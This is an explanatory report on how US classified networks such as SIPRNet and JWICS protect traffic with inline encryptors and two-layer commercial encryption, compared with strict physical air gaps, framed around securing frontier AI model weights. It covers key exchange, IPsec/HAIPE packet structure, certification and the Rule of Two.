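# Encrypted classified networks and physical air gaps: what each protects, and which suits frontier AI training

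## What separates a classified network from a public one

A classified network is a computer network on which a government lets its staff handle official secrets. Most such networks span many buildings, often in several countries. The United States mostly encrypts the secrets that travel between them. A device at the edge of each site scrambles all outgoing traffic, which then crosses cables and satellites that other people may own or watch, and a matching device at the far end unscrambles it. A network joined this way is called an encrypted network. The alternative is a physical air gap, where no link leaves the site and people carry data in and out by hand. The choice between the two once concerned mainly armed forces and intelligence agencies. It now also concerns the companies that train the most capable AI models, because training produces a file of learned numbers, called the model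 weights, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

### SIPRNet and JWICS

The US government classifies information by the harm its release could do, and it keeps separate networks for Secret material and for Top Secret material, the higher level. SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, is the military's network for Secret material. Its roughly half a million users send email and files and read internal web pages. It also carries the Global Command and Control System, the software commanders use to follow and direct their forces, so an outage can disrupt military operations as well as office work. *Pentagon's secret communications network to get upgrade from Booz Allen* (Demarest, 2022) quotes a senior official as saying that "the 'fight' is fought on SIPRNet".

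The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which supplies the Pentagon's communications, runs the SIPRNet backbone and is taking over more of the IT connected to it. Harper (2026) reported in August, in *DISA issues additional notice to industry for massive migration of combatant commands*, that DISA is to move the combatant commands, the joint headquarters that direct US forces around the world, to a shared environment called DoDNet by the end of fiscal 2028. The move covers their common-use IT on both SIPRNet and its unclassified sister network, NIPRNet.

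The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), the Top Secret counterpart to SIPRNet. JWICS also carries "sensitive compartmented information", which people with a Top Secret clearance may see only if they have also been granted access to its compartment. The trade outlet Breaking Defense traces JWICS to the Gulf War. According to MeriTalk, also a trade outlet, it began as a video link between DIA headquarters and the Pentagon and now has hundreds of thousands of users. In a talk carried by MilitarySpot, DIA official Suzanne White said that people had come to treat JWICS as "the daily system" instead of switching back and forth to SIPRNet.

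Classified networks differ from public ones in that their terminals are in guarded rooms, their users hold clearances and log in with smart cards, no open route leads to the internet, and every line out has an encryptor. The hardware is much the same. DIA's chief information officer, in ExecutiveGov's *Doug Cossa on DIA's Modernization Plan for Top-Secret Network*, listed routers, switches and encryption devices, which also make up a commercial network. DIA's network and SIPRNet both use the internet's own protocols, and their speeds are ordinary. SIPRNet connections once ranged from 56 kilobits to 1 gigabit per second, and ExecutiveGov reported that DISA later raised the network's capacity from 1 to 10 gigabits.

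### One message, from desk to desk

Suppose a logistics officer on a base in Virginia emails a colleague on a base in Germany over SIPRNet. The officer's computer cuts the email into packets, labels each one with the address of the destination machine, and sends them over the building's wiring to a local router. Anyone who tapped that wiring could read them.

At the boundary of the base, the packets reach an inline network encryptor, a box with one port facing inward and one facing outward. On most of these networks it is a TACLANE, made by General Dynamics. The box encrypts each packet whole, including its addresses, puts the result inside a new packet addressed from the Virginia encryptor to the German one, and sends that out through the outward port. Engineers call this a tunnel, and the equipment along the way handles only the outer packet. The cables, leased circuits and satellite hops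 that carry it are the transport. For SIPRNet, that is largely the military's own Defense Information Systems Network (DISN), though the method would work over any network. The German encryptor strips off the outer packet, decrypts the contents, and passes the original packet to the local router as if the two bases shared a building.

| Stretch of the journey | State of the message | Side |
| --- | --- | --- |
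| Sender's computer, wiring and router in Virginia | Readable | Red |
| Virginia encryptor | Readable going in, ciphertext coming out | Boundary |
| Fibre, leased circuits, satellite hops | Ciphertext, with the two encryptors' addresses in the clear | Black |
| German encryptor | Ciphertext going in, readable coming out | Boundary |
| Router, wiring and recipient's computer in Germany | Readable | Red |

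Red and black are standard terms. *RED/BLACK concept*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency, defines the concept as the separation of circuits and equipment that handle classified plain text (red) from those that handle unclassified information (black). The design depends on treating classified information, even a war plan, as unclassified once it is encrypted. Operators assume that an enemy may record the encryptor's output, and they can send it over a telephone company's network.

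The table simplifies an email's path, which usually includes a stop at a mail server. If that server is at a third base, the message leaves one tunnel there, is stored in a form the server can read, and then enters another tunnel. (Users can also encrypt individual emails, but the network does not depend on this.) The encryptors protect messages only between sites. They do not protect a message on a red-side machine that a spy has a login for or that someone has infected with malicious software.

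### Keys, key exchange and signatures

The encryptors mainly use symmetric encryption, in which both ends hold the same secret key, k. The encryptor in Virginia computes the ciphertext c = E(k, m) from the message m, and the one in Germany reverses it, m = D(k, c). Only k has to stay secret. Public systems mostly use the Advanced Encryption Standard, which is published, although the National Security Agency (NSA) also has classified algorithms for government equipment. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, about 10⁷⁷, which is too many for anyone to try them all. The method is fast enough for heavy traffic, but it is hard to get the same key to both ends without anyone else seeing it. Couriers can carry keys, but in a network of 100 sites where every pair has its own, they must deliver 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 keys and then replace them on schedule.

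Public-key exchange lets two parties agree on a key over a line that others are listening to. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) describes the best-known form, Diffie-Hellman-Merkle. Each side sends the other a public value, then combines the one it receives with a private value of its own. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 23 and 5. Alice secretly picks 7, computes 5⁷, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 17. Bob secretly picks 9, does the same with 5⁹, and sends 11. Alice then raises 11 to the power 7, divides by 23 and gets a remainder of 7. Bob raises 17 to the power 9 and also gets a remainder of 7, because both have in effect computed 5⁶³. They can then derive a symmetric key from that shared number. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 17 and 11, and would have to work back to one of the secret exponents. That takes a minute with numbers this small, but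 nobody has published a practical way to do it on an ordinary computer when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. A large enough quantum computer could do it.

Bob cannot tell who sent the 17, so an attacker who controls the line could run one exchange with Alice and another with Bob, and read everything while passing it along. Digital signatures prevent this. Alice has a private key, which she keeps secret, and a matching public key, which Bob already trusts. She uses the private key to compute a signature on her half of the exchange, and Bob checks it with the public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the message or signed it with a different key. Anyone can still read a signed message, but the signature shows where it came from and that it arrived intact, which is also why equipment makers sign the software updates they send to their devices.

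### Two meanings of "air gap"

A strict air gap has no connection across it, so there is no network traffic to encrypt. The standard definition, which goes back to Shirey's glossary, says that two systems have an air gap between them if they are not physically connected and data passes between them only by hand, under human control. In 2022, members of the CA/Browser Forum, which sets rules for the certificates behind secure websites, tried to adapt this definition for their own standard. *Definition of "Air Gapped"* (Josefowitz, 2022) replies to a proposal to add the words "or wirelessly", because a definition that rules out only physical connections could allow a Wi-Fi link. Waterfall Security's *Cross Domain Solutions eBook* (2025) gives the traditional meaning as no cable, no Wi-Fi, no optical fibre, "no nothing". Data still gets in and out on USB sticks, on laptops or inside new equipment.

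People now often use "air gap" more loosely. Waterfall Security, a vendor in this market, warns that the term is also applied to networks with an indirect connection to the internet. TechTarget's *air gapping* lists "logical air gaps" alongside physical ones, and a logical gap can consist of encryption and access rules that separate systems on the same network. An older official glossary entry, NIST's *logical perimeter*, uses "air gap" to mean the point at which a responsible person reviews a system's output before it goes to anyone outside.

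People often call SIPRNet air-gapped. That is accurate if they mean that it is not connected to the internet, or that encryption separates it from the other traffic on its transport. It is not air-gapped by the strict definition, because its ciphertext continuously leaves the building on lines that run through other people's territory. A buyer who expects an "air-gapped" network to be a sealed room may instead get a pair of encryptors and a leased line. That may still be a good purchase, but it carries different risks.

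From here on, this report uses "physical air gap" only in the strict sense, meaning that no communications link, encrypted or not, leaves the protected site. A hall of a hundred thousand networked computers has a physical air gap if no link crosses the site's perimeter. An encrypted fibre between two rooms on opposite sides of a city rules one out, however good the encryption.

### Gateways between networks

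An encryptor connects sites that work at the same classification level, but information often has to move between levels. A planner using SIPRNet may want a weather forecast from an unclassified network, or troops with only a Secret clearance may need a paragraph from an intelligence summary on JWICS. Such traffic passes through a controlled gateway called a cross-domain solution.

One type gives a person access without moving the data. The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which keeps the US government's glossary for this field, describes it as letting a single device reach data in different security domains. The older arrangement is a switch that connects one keyboard and screen to several separate computers, one for each network. The other type transfers data, usually through a guard. A guard connects to each network but does not forward packets between them as a router would.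 It ends the incoming connection, takes out the content and checks it against a list of rules, which might cover the file's format, its classification label or the words in it. It opens a new connection on the other side only after this check, and sends what passed. Unlike a firewall, which mostly controls which services may connect, a guard has to check the information itself, and do so reliably even while under attack.

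Traffic going up to the more secret network can bring in malicious software, and traffic coming down can leak secrets. Encryption prevents neither, because encryptors transmit infected files just as they do clean ones. A network can therefore have faultless encryption on every line and still be open to the outside through a badly configured guard. A physical air gap rules out such gateways along with every other link. Waterfall Security does not count a traditional air gap as a cross-domain solution because no information crosses it online. Any checking is done on the disks and machines that people carry across.

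### Three positions

Supporters of government-certified encryptors argue that if a device has Type 1 certification, NSA's approval for equipment that protects classified information, it does not matter who owns or watches the network carrying the traffic, so distant sites can work as one. Supporters of layered commercial encryption argue that two approved commercial products, one wrapped inside the other, can protect the same secrets because an attacker would have to break both, and that this equipment is easier to buy and replace. Supporters of a physical air gap argue that nobody can record and decrypt traffic from a link that does not exist, or break in through it, and that for some secrets this is worth giving up remote work.

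Supporters of encrypted networks and supporters of air gaps disagree about whether a buyer can trust the equipment and its makers, and about who has custody of the keys. They also disagree about how much an observer can learn from the size, timing and endpoints of encrypted traffic, and about whether shared lines will stay up when someone tries to take them down. A secret that must last thirty years calls for more caution than one that is stale in a week, since ciphertext recorded today may become readable later. Another open question is how many actual breaches came through the encrypted link and how many went around it.

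## The case for encrypting over untrusted links

The US military's case for encrypted networks starts from the assumption that an adversary already has access to the link. The Joint Staff restated this assumption on 3 August 2026 in CJCSI 6211.02E, its instruction on using the Defense Information Systems Network (DISN). Under the instruction, all wide-area transport counts as untrusted, including the military's own, and users must rely on cryptography to keep their traffic secret.

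The Joint Staff also tells users to minimise tunnelling classified data over transport outside the DISN. A unit that needs such a tunnel must get approval, and the equipment at each end must be in a facility fit for the classified traffic, because the traffic is readable there.

The two rules seem to conflict. If a good encryptor makes the owner of the line irrelevant, it is odd to prefer one owner's lines. The most likely explanation is that encryption protects only the contents. If a unit buys its own broadband connection and puts an approved encryptor on it, an eavesdropper can read no more than on the DISN. But DISA cannot monitor the line or route around a break in it, and the company that runs it can see when the two ends communicate. A circuit that DISA leases from a telephone company is part of the DISN, while one that a base orders for itself is not, so "non-DISN" does not mean the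 same thing as "commercial".

An older document, *SIPRNET Customer Connection Process Guide* (Alvarez, 2002), gives an idea of what approval involves. It told organisations that wanted a direct SIPRNet connection to submit a security package at least 60 days before they hoped to go live. DISA installed the line but did not switch it on until its staff had reviewed the package and issued an interim approval. They then checked the live connection before giving final approval. A contractor also needed a military sponsor, the Joint Staff's agreement that the connection was necessary, and accreditation of its building by the Defense Security Service. DISA's installers worked only as far as the red side of the encryptor, and the customer was responsible for everything beyond it.

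### Who owns the lines

Official documents show that SIPRNet is a government-controlled network built from both owned and leased links, though people often describe it and JWICS as riding on commercial lines. The Congressional Budget Office's *Issues Associated with the Global Information Grid Bandwidth Expansion* (2005) describes the DISN at the time the Pentagon was enlarging its core. The Defense Department owned and maintained some links and leased others from telecommunications companies. Most links in the enlarged core were leased, though the programme was also laying some of its own. Leasing was cheap because companies had laid far too much fibre in the late 1990s, and by estimates at the time only 2 to 5 percent of it was in use.

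DISA was buying as well as renting. Its contract notice *Global Information Grid* (2003) announced the award of two multi-year contracts to procure fibre infrastructure. As DISA moved SIPRNet onto the new core, Shannon's *DISN* (2008) listed among the aims making the most of the core's bandwidth and minimising dependence on commercial leased bandwidth. Osborn's *Defense Information Systems Network (DISN)* (2018) still described the DISN as a combination of "DoD owned and leased" networks, with 38,900 miles of optical fibre and 17,000 circuits. DISA's *Lookbook Winter Edition 2023* (2023) gives more than 100,000 miles of land and undersea fibre, several thousand leased circuits and 355 delivery nodes, the points where users' traffic joins and leaves. The two sets of figures probably do not count the same things, so they are poor evidence of growth. Neither source gives the share of the mileage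 that the government owns.

Leased links also give the customer different degrees of control. Dark fibre is glass with no equipment attached, so the customer supplies the lasers and switches. With a leased wavelength, the carrier's equipment generates and amplifies the light. With an ordinary leased circuit, it handles the customer's data too. DISA uses dark fibre heavily inside the United States but pays a contractor to look after it. GovConWire's *Lumen Receives $196M DISA Fiber Network Support Contract* (2021) reported that Lumen, a telecommunications company, would operate and maintain the fibre until September 2028. Defense and Munitions' *Lumen Technologies* describes a later contract under which Lumen runs DISA's fibre backbone and builds new fibre for it. According to a post that Lumen sponsored on Breaking Defense (2023), the company was also installing 100-gigabit wavelengths for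 DISA on Google's transatlantic Grace Hopper cable.

In an interview in AFCEA's *DISA Secures a Global Critical Infrastructure*, Fred Ruonavar, DISA's chief of mission assurance, said that most of the agency's commercial infrastructure was overseas. Some of it crossed countries where the United States had no presence, he said, and DISA had trouble getting accurate information on the routes its circuits took.

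The evidence on JWICS is thinner. In a footnote, the Congressional Budget Office mentions that the intelligence agencies ran a network similar to the DISN that shared some of the DISN's nodes, but it does not name JWICS there or say who owned the lines. Osborn lists JWICS with SIPRNet and NIPRNet in a diagram of future DISN transport. That suggests at least some shared transport, but it does not support a figure for either network.

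The military's own transport network has weaknesses that help explain why the Joint Staff distrusts it. A contractor's staff maintain the backbone, which runs for tens of thousands of miles that nobody can guard. Classified traffic also shares fibre with unclassified traffic, and the unclassified network connects to the internet. In the design the Congressional Budget Office reviewed, routers kept the two apart by labelling packets, which works only if engineers configure the labels correctly. If someone misconfigures them, or an intruder takes over a router, encryption still keeps the classified packets unreadable.

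In 2005 the Pentagon still trusted links inside the United States more than links abroad. It added a second layer of encryption to whole links outside the continental United States. Inside the country, it thought outsiders were unlikely to be able to monitor the core, so it did not require the padding that hides packet sizes. The 2026 instruction makes no such exception for domestic lines.

When a network relies on encryption rather than the line for secrecy, its operators can use almost any line that works. DISA's director, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, gave an example from Operation Epic Fury, the military campaign then under way, at a March hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Enterprise Security and Information Technology Operations* (2026). His staff met daily to work out which links had failed and whether they had to "lease a new circuit on the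 fly". Forces could fall back from undersea cable to land fibre, or to military or commercial satellites. They would have had far fewer replacements to choose from if secrecy had depended on who owned the line.

### From the ARPANET to SIPRNet

The method is almost as old as packet switching. On the ARPANET, the Defense Department research network that preceded the internet, each packet passed through a chain of switches, and every switch had to read the packet's address to forward it. The usual military device of the time, a link encryptor, scrambled everything on a single line, including addresses, so a second encryptor had to unscramble it at the next switch. Every switch would have held readable secrets and needed its own guards, which was impractical because the switches stood in university computer rooms.

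In the mid-1970s Bolt Beranek and Newman, the company that had built those switches, produced the Private Line Interface, a device that encrypted a message's contents but left the network address readable. The switches could therefore forward the message without being able to read it, and two classified sites could exchange messages over a network shared with uncleared users. The device's keys had to be set by hand at both ends. A later research system called BCR, for black-crypto-red, applied the same approach to the new internet protocols and obtained keys from a central server. In the 1980s NSA sponsored BLACKER, which did the same for the military's operational data network and had to meet much stricter standards of assurance.

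NSA based HAIPE, its specification for High Assurance Internet Protocol Encryptors, on IPsec, a standard for encrypting packets that internet engineers had published in the 1990s. Critics told Congress that the new design would be less secure than the one it replaced, which encrypted traffic at a lower level of the network. The Congressional Budget Office found that specialists still disagreed, but that NSA's staff had looked at both designs and saw no reason to prefer the old one.

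SIPRNet was slow to give up link encryptors. In 2002 Alvarez listed link encryptors as the equipment for customers, and any Ethernet cable a customer ran to a SIPRNet hub router counted as red. The hubs therefore handled readable traffic and had to be guarded like the bases they served. HAIPE is still only one of the methods in use. Osborn listed a SIPRNet refresh in 2018 under the name "Ethernet Security Specification", which covers encryptors that work on Ethernet frames, one level below internet packets.

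### A packet's passage through a HAIPE

The logistics officer's email from Virginia to Germany shows what a HAIPE encryptor does. NSA does not publish the full HAIPE specification, but its main steps are the same as those of IPsec, a public standard.

1. A packet arrives at the Virginia encryptor's red port. The encryptor compares its source, destination and type with a list of policy rules. A rule can say to protect the packet, to drop it or, on ordinary IPsec equipment, to let it through unencrypted. A HAIPE allows almost nothing through unencrypted, and it drops a packet that matches no rule.

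2. The encryptor finds out which remote encryptor stands in front of the destination. It then looks up its security association with that device, a record of what the two have agreed: the algorithm, the key, an identifying number and a counter for the packets sent so far.

3. If there is no such record, the two encryptors authenticate each other and agree on a key, or they use one that their operators loaded in advance.

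4. The encryptor adds a few bytes of padding to the packet and encrypts all of it, original addresses included.

5. It computes an integrity tag, a short value that depends on the key and on every bit of the ciphertext. The tag also covers the identifying number and the packet counter, which travel unencrypted.

6. It puts on the outer header, addressed from its own black port to the one in Germany, and sends the result out over the DISN.

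7. In Germany the encryptor uses the identifying number to find its copy of the record. It rejects any packet whose counter value it has already accepted, which stops an attacker from recording a packet and sending it again. It recomputes the tag, and if even one bit has changed it throws the packet away.

8. If the tag is right, the encryptor decrypts the packet, checks that its inner addresses are ones this tunnel may carry, and sends it out through the red port.

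This is tunnel mode. IPsec also has a transport mode, which encrypts a packet's contents but leaves its original header readable. The Congressional Budget Office points out that those headers could let an observer work out the structure of the classified networks behind the encryptors. In tunnel mode, the observer learns at most about the core. Tunnel mode also helps at a site with two lines into the core, because the outer address ensures that a packet reaches the encryptor that can decrypt it.

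### The same packet in bytes

The size of a HAIPE packet depends on the version and its settings, so public IPsec is a simpler example. In this example, IPsec protects a 1,400-byte packet in tunnel mode with AES-GCM, a common way of using the Advanced Encryption Standard that encrypts data and computes the authentication tag together.

| Part of the new packet | Bytes | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
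| Outer header | 20 | Carries the addresses of the two encryptors |
| ESP header | 8 | Four bytes identify the security association and four hold the packet counter |
| Initialisation value | 8 | Makes the encryption of each packet different |
| Encrypted payload | 1,404 | The original 1,400 bytes, two bytes of padding and a two-byte trailer |
| Integrity tag | 16 | Reveals any alteration |
| Total | 1,456 | |

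This format is IPsec's Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP). The trailer records the amount of padding and the type of packet inside. The encrypted part must be a multiple of four bytes long, so a 1,400-byte packet plus the two bytes for those trailer fields needs two bytes of padding, which brings the total to 1,404.

AES works on blocks of 16 bytes. In GCM the encryptor does not feed the message into AES at all. It encrypts a series of counter values and combines the results with the message, so that for each block

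cᵢ = mᵢ ⊕ E(k, N ‖ i)

where mᵢ is a block of the packet, N is a number used only once, i is the block counter, ‖ means that the two are written one after the other, and ⊕ means adding bit by bit without carrying. The 1,404 bytes need 88 blocks, with four bytes of the last one left over. N consists of the eight-byte initialisation value and four more bytes that both encryptors already know.

N must never repeat under the same key. If it did, two packets would have the same E values, and an eavesdropper could cancel those values out by combining the two ciphertexts. This would leave the two messages combined with each other, and an analyst can often recover both from that. The repeat would also help an attacker forge tags. A box with a faulty counter could therefore reveal secrets even if it implemented AES perfectly.

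The extra 56 bytes add 4 percent to this packet, but they matter more for small ones. A typical compressed voice packet almost doubles, from 60 bytes to 116. Many networks carry no packet larger than 1,500 bytes, so the largest that fits through this tunnel in one piece is 1,446 bytes. Senders have to keep their packets to that size or smaller, or some device has to split them.

The HAIPE version that the Congressional Budget Office examined had a similar overhead, at about 60 bytes in tunnel mode and about 40 in transport mode. NSA was then preparing options to reduce these to 38 and 18. The difference matters on a narrow satellite or radio channel but hardly at all on a fibre backbone. The National Academies' *Information Assurance*, an appendix to a study of naval communications, concluded that a separate secure-voice system was more efficient than HAIPE, including the version still in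 preparation, wherever bandwidth was short.

### What NSA adds, and what it keeps secret

NSA's HAIPE specification builds on IPsec. It narrows the choices that IPsec leaves open, so that encryptors from different manufacturers work together and an administrator has fewer ways to weaken them. It also lets encryptors find each other, send one encrypted stream to many sites at once, and pad packets to hide their true length from observers. The devices are tied to NSA's system for making and distributing keys. A HAIPE can run public algorithms such as AES or classified ones that NSA designed.

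NSA keeps the classified algorithms secret, along with much of the detailed specification and the requirements a device must meet. A sound design should stay secure even if an enemy captures a device and learns how it works, as long as the keys stay safe. Secrecy makes the enemy's work harder, but it also prevents outside researchers from looking for mistakes, and buyers have to trust NSA's judgement.

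That judgement is the Type 1 certification, which NSA gives for information up to a stated level of classification. The examiners check that the device uses its algorithms correctly, but much of their work goes beyond the algorithms. They study how the device generates random numbers, how it stores and erases keys, and whether someone could open it without leaving a trace. They check that a failed part won't make it send readable traffic out of the wrong port. They also review how the manufacturer builds and delivers the device.

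Another set of tests deals with stray signals, because a device that encrypts perfectly can still leak its input through radio emissions, its power cable or faint traces on the outgoing line. During the Second World War, engineers at Bell Laboratories noticed that each time an encryption machine stepped, a spike appeared on an oscilloscope across the room, and they found they could recover the plain text from these spikes. The protective measures are now called TEMPEST.

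Because red and black must stay apart, a typical high-assurance encryptor is close to being two computers in one case, one for the red port and one for the black, each with its own processor and memory. User traffic can cross between them only through a cryptographic module. Power-supply filters and metal shielding keep red signals from reaching black wiring. An attacker who takes over the black-side processor through a flaw in its network software can steal only ciphertext from it.

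The separation cannot be total, because the two halves have to share a little information, such as a packet's urgency or the packet size the black network will accept. Designers keep this bypass as narrow as they can and check what goes through it. The device also tests itself, stops sending if a test fails, and erases its keys if someone opens the case. An ordinary router running IPsec may have a single processor handling both readable and encrypted packets, so one software flaw can expose everything.

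### The price of a certified box

The government treats most Type 1 devices as controlled items. A device without keys is normally unclassified, but its owner must account for it by serial number and report its loss, and only authorised people may have access to it. In the process Alvarez described, each site needed a custodian for its cryptographic equipment, and keys alone could take up to six weeks to arrive. Customers had to put in a request to move DISA's encryptors, even within their own site, and some who had moved them themselves had caused faults. A new connection took about 150 days from the formal order. Some people in DISA spoke of 30 days, which the guide called a valid goal but "simply not possible on a regular basis". These figures are more than twenty years old, though the accounting rules still apply. The encryptor was only one reason for the wait, along with the leased circuit,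 the paperwork and the last stretch of cable on the base.

Network plans also have to wait for encryptors to be certified. NSA certified one of the first HAIPEs for the enlarged DISN core in February 2004, five months later than planned. The faster models were further behind, and the fibre was nearly ready. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the new core would offer about 80 times the total capacity of the old system, but with the first encryptors, its capacity for encrypted traffic would only double.

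SIPRNet ran into the same problem later. In May 2008, ten of its European sites were waiting for cryptographic equipment before they could move to the new core, according to Shannon. DISA also expected SIPRNet's core to be ready for IPv6, the newer version of the internet protocol, in July 2010, two years after the core of NIPRNet, the unclassified network. The only obstacle it listed for SIPRNet was developing HAIPEs that could handle IPv6.

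Frequent new versions also caused compatibility problems. The National Academies counted five generations of these encryptors, the last still in planning, within a few years of the Navy's starting its shore network in 2000. That was faster than large organisations replace their equipment, and NSA only required each version to work with the one before it. A fleet that skipped an upgrade could therefore be unable to communicate with one that had not. All of this evidence comes from HAIPE's first decade, when the specification was changing fastest, so it is a weak guide to how long certification takes today.

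The third drawback comes from the separation of red and black. On the open internet, routers constantly exchange information about which addresses they can reach, and they find another path when a line fails. Red-side routers have information about the classified networks, and black-side routers have information about the state of the transport, but the encryptor between them must not let them exchange it.

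Early HAIPEs therefore relied largely on static routes, which an administrator entered by hand in a table listing the remote encryptor for each block of red addresses. In a network of 100 sites that all exchange traffic directly, adding one more means changing all 100 existing tables. If a headquarters moves and keeps its addresses, the other sites continue encrypting its traffic for the old location until someone corrects their tables. Later versions can discover each other automatically. Engineers can also build another tunnel inside the encrypted one so that red routers at distant sites can exchange routes as if directly connected, but this adds another header to every packet. Even then, a red router cannot directly detect congestion or a cut cable on the black side. It detects only that replies have stopped, and must wait long enough to confirm the failure before trying another route.

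## The case for two layers of commercial encryption

NSA certifies Type 1 encryptors, but its Commercial Solutions for Classified (CSfC) programme lets agencies protect classified data without them. An agency uses two commercial encryption products, one behind the other, because NSA would not accept either alone. It may then send data classified up to Top Secret over a network it does not trust.

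NSA policy requires the agency to consider CSfC first when a customer needs to protect classified data. But NSA also says that CSfC "has not replaced Type 1" and that it will keep supporting customers whose needs only government equipment can meet. It says CSfC may be able to replace a TACLANE, depending on the requirements and on the official who has to approve the system.

### Speed, cost and handling

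The main argument for two commercial layers is speed. The maker of a Type 1 device designs it for the government and then waits for NSA to certify it. A maker of commercial gateways already has a product, which an independent laboratory tests against a published list of security requirements called a protection profile. NSA says the evaluation can take less than 90 days and must not exceed 180. The maker also signs an agreement with NSA, which then adds the product to its list of approved components, updated every two or three weeks. Customers choose from the list and follow a design that NSA has already approved. According to NSA's customer handbook, they can have a system working "in months, not years".

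The figures on cost are weaker. An article in Military Embedded Systems, which the defence supplier Curtiss-Wright carries on its website, contrasts "a fraction of the cost" for CSfC with the millions of dollars and several years that Type 1 certification typically takes. But the manufacturer pays for certification, and a base that buys an encryptor already on the market pays only its share, through the price. NSA claims only "potential cost savings" from competition between suppliers and gives no figure.

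CSfC also reduces the handling burden, because a commercial gateway doesn't need the custodian and serial-number accounts that go with a controlled cryptographic item. NSA makes a similar argument about protected distribution systems, the guarded conduits that some sites use for classified cabling. It says that systems that depend on controlled equipment may cost more and need more logistics than newer designs. It sees "a strong business case" for replacing them with CSfC, but tells customers to do their own cost analysis.

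### The multi-site design

NSA publishes its approved designs as capability packages. The Multi-Site Connectivity package, the alternative to HAIPE, joins networks of the same security level through two nested, independent encryption tunnels. Other packages cover mobile devices, campus Wi-Fi and stored data. The Multi-Site Connectivity package descends from NSA's *Multi-Site Virtual Private Network Capability Package* (2012). NSA's *Multi-Site Connectivity Capability Package* (2018), version 1.1, set out the same basic two-tunnel design in detail. The current version, 1.3.0, was approved on 27 March 2026, according to NSA's *Capability Packages*.

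In this design, an inner encryptor encrypts the logistics officer's email from Virginia to Germany, and an outer encryptor then encrypts it again. In Germany, the outer encryptor removes the outer layer and the inner encryptor removes the inner one. NSA uses the term grey for the stretch of network between the two encryptors at each end, which a HAIPE site does not have.

| Network | What it carries | Who controls it | Physical protection in the 2018 package |
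| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | Readable classified data | The owner or a trusted third party | That of a classified network |
| Grey | Data encrypted once, and the traffic that manages the outer equipment | The owner or a trusted third party | The same as for red |
| Black | Data encrypted twice | Often a third party that the owner does not trust | None assumed |

NSA trusts a commercial encryptor much less than a Type 1 device, as its rules for the grey network show. Data encrypted by one HAIPE can go out over a telephone company's lines, while data encrypted by one commercial gateway still has to stay in a room fit for classified equipment. The 2018 package also excluded any network whose grey-side addresses were classified, because those addresses get only the outer layer of encryption.

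Each layer can use either IPsec or MACsec, a standard that encrypts Ethernet frames. No other protocol may carry users' data across the grey or black network. Administrators' commands and logs must travel inside SSH, TLS, IPsec or MACsec. The owner decides which supporting protocols the network needs, such as those that set clocks or look up addresses, and must block the rest. The outer encryptor may not run routing protocols, so a firewall on one side of it must do any automatic rerouting. Commercial equipment therefore still has the barrier between red and black routing that causes problems in HAIPE networks, although a 2026 annex offers large networks some routing options.

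A second IPsec layer also adds more bytes to each packet. With the public IPsec settings used earlier for a single tunnel, a 1,400-byte packet grows to 1,456 bytes after the inner encryptor and 1,512 after the outer one, which is too big for a network with a 1,500-byte limit. The largest packet that can be sent without being split falls from 1,446 bytes with one layer to 1,390 with two. A 60-byte voice packet grows to 172 bytes with both layers.

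NSA also separates the people and machines that run the two layers. One workstation, on the grey network, may manage only the outer encryptor, and another, on the red network, may manage only the inner one. If a single workstation controlled both layers, an intruder who took it over could switch off both. Staff may not use either workstation for ordinary office work. When one site manages all the others and the gateways identify themselves with certificates, that site has one certificate authority on the red network for the inner gateways and another on the grey network for the outer ones.

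Several networks can share the outer layer. A site with Secret and Top Secret networks uses a separate inner encryptor for each and can send both through one outer encryptor. Filters on the grey side stop the two networks from reaching each other.

### What changed by 2026

In 2018 a site needed an outer firewall if its black network was the public internet. The firewall had to be a separate device, and its outward-facing side could admit only IPsec or MACsec traffic addressed to the outer encryptor. Version 1.3.0 extends the requirement to untrusted networks such as the public internet. The Joint Staff now counts all wide-area transport as untrusted, so the requirement, read strictly, could also apply to a site on the military's own DISN.

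The other change is to the algorithms. NSA describes both tunnels as using AES with 256-bit keys and older public-key methods that a large quantum computer could break. The March 2026 key-management annex adds algorithms from CNSA 2.0, NSA's newer list, which includes methods designed to resist such a computer. For now these are "objective" requirements, which improve on the mandatory "threshold" requirements and may later replace them. A companion annex lets customers protect their tunnels against quantum computers by loading secret symmetric keys into the encryptors in advance, but this brings back some of the key handling that commercial equipment was meant to reduce.

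### Registration and approval

Besides choosing two products from the list, a customer must register any CSfC system that protects national security data. NSA asks customers to contact it before they buy equipment or settle the design. The customer obtains a registration number, builds and tests the system in a controlled setting, and then sends NSA a compliance checklist, network diagrams, test results and several planning documents, including one on how it will keep operating in an emergency. If NSA finds the system compliant, it sends a letter acknowledging the registration, which is valid for one year.

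The customer's authorising official, who decides whether a system may operate, must sign the form. According to NSA's *Solution Registration*, archived in 2020, the signature confirms that the official accepts the risk of using the system, and that the system either follows the package or has NSA's approval for its deviations. A senior NSA official bears the risk in the published design, and the customer is responsible for building the system to that design and keeping it that way.

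For CSfC, NSA relies on the customer's tests and on a checklist that the customer's own official has confirmed. None of the steps it lists is an inspection by NSA staff. With Type 1, NSA's examiners study the device itself before anyone can use it. CSfC saves time partly by leaving more of the checking to laboratories and customers.

### The Rule of Two

CSfC follows what people in the field call the Rule of Two, which requires two completely independent layers of encryption to protect the data. In their briefing on the programme, *Commercial Solutions for Classified*, Dunker and Green say the inner and outer components must be "diverse". The layers' independence matters a great deal, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows.

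Suppose each layer has a 1 percent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent. Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures come from a cause that breaks both layers at once. The chance of losing both layers to that cause is 0.1 percent. Each layer also has a 0.9 percent chance of failing independently, so the chance that both do is 0.009², or about 0.008 percent. The total is about 0.11 percent, roughly eleven times the chance when all failures are independent.

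In general, if p is the chance that one layer fails and s is the share of failures that the layers have in common, the chance that both fail is approximately

P = sp + (1 − s)²p²

| Share of failures in common | Chance that both layers fail | Improvement over one layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.01% | 100 times |
| 1% | 0.02% | 50 times |
| 10% | 0.11% | 9 times |
| 50% | 0.50% | 2 times |
| All | 1% | None |

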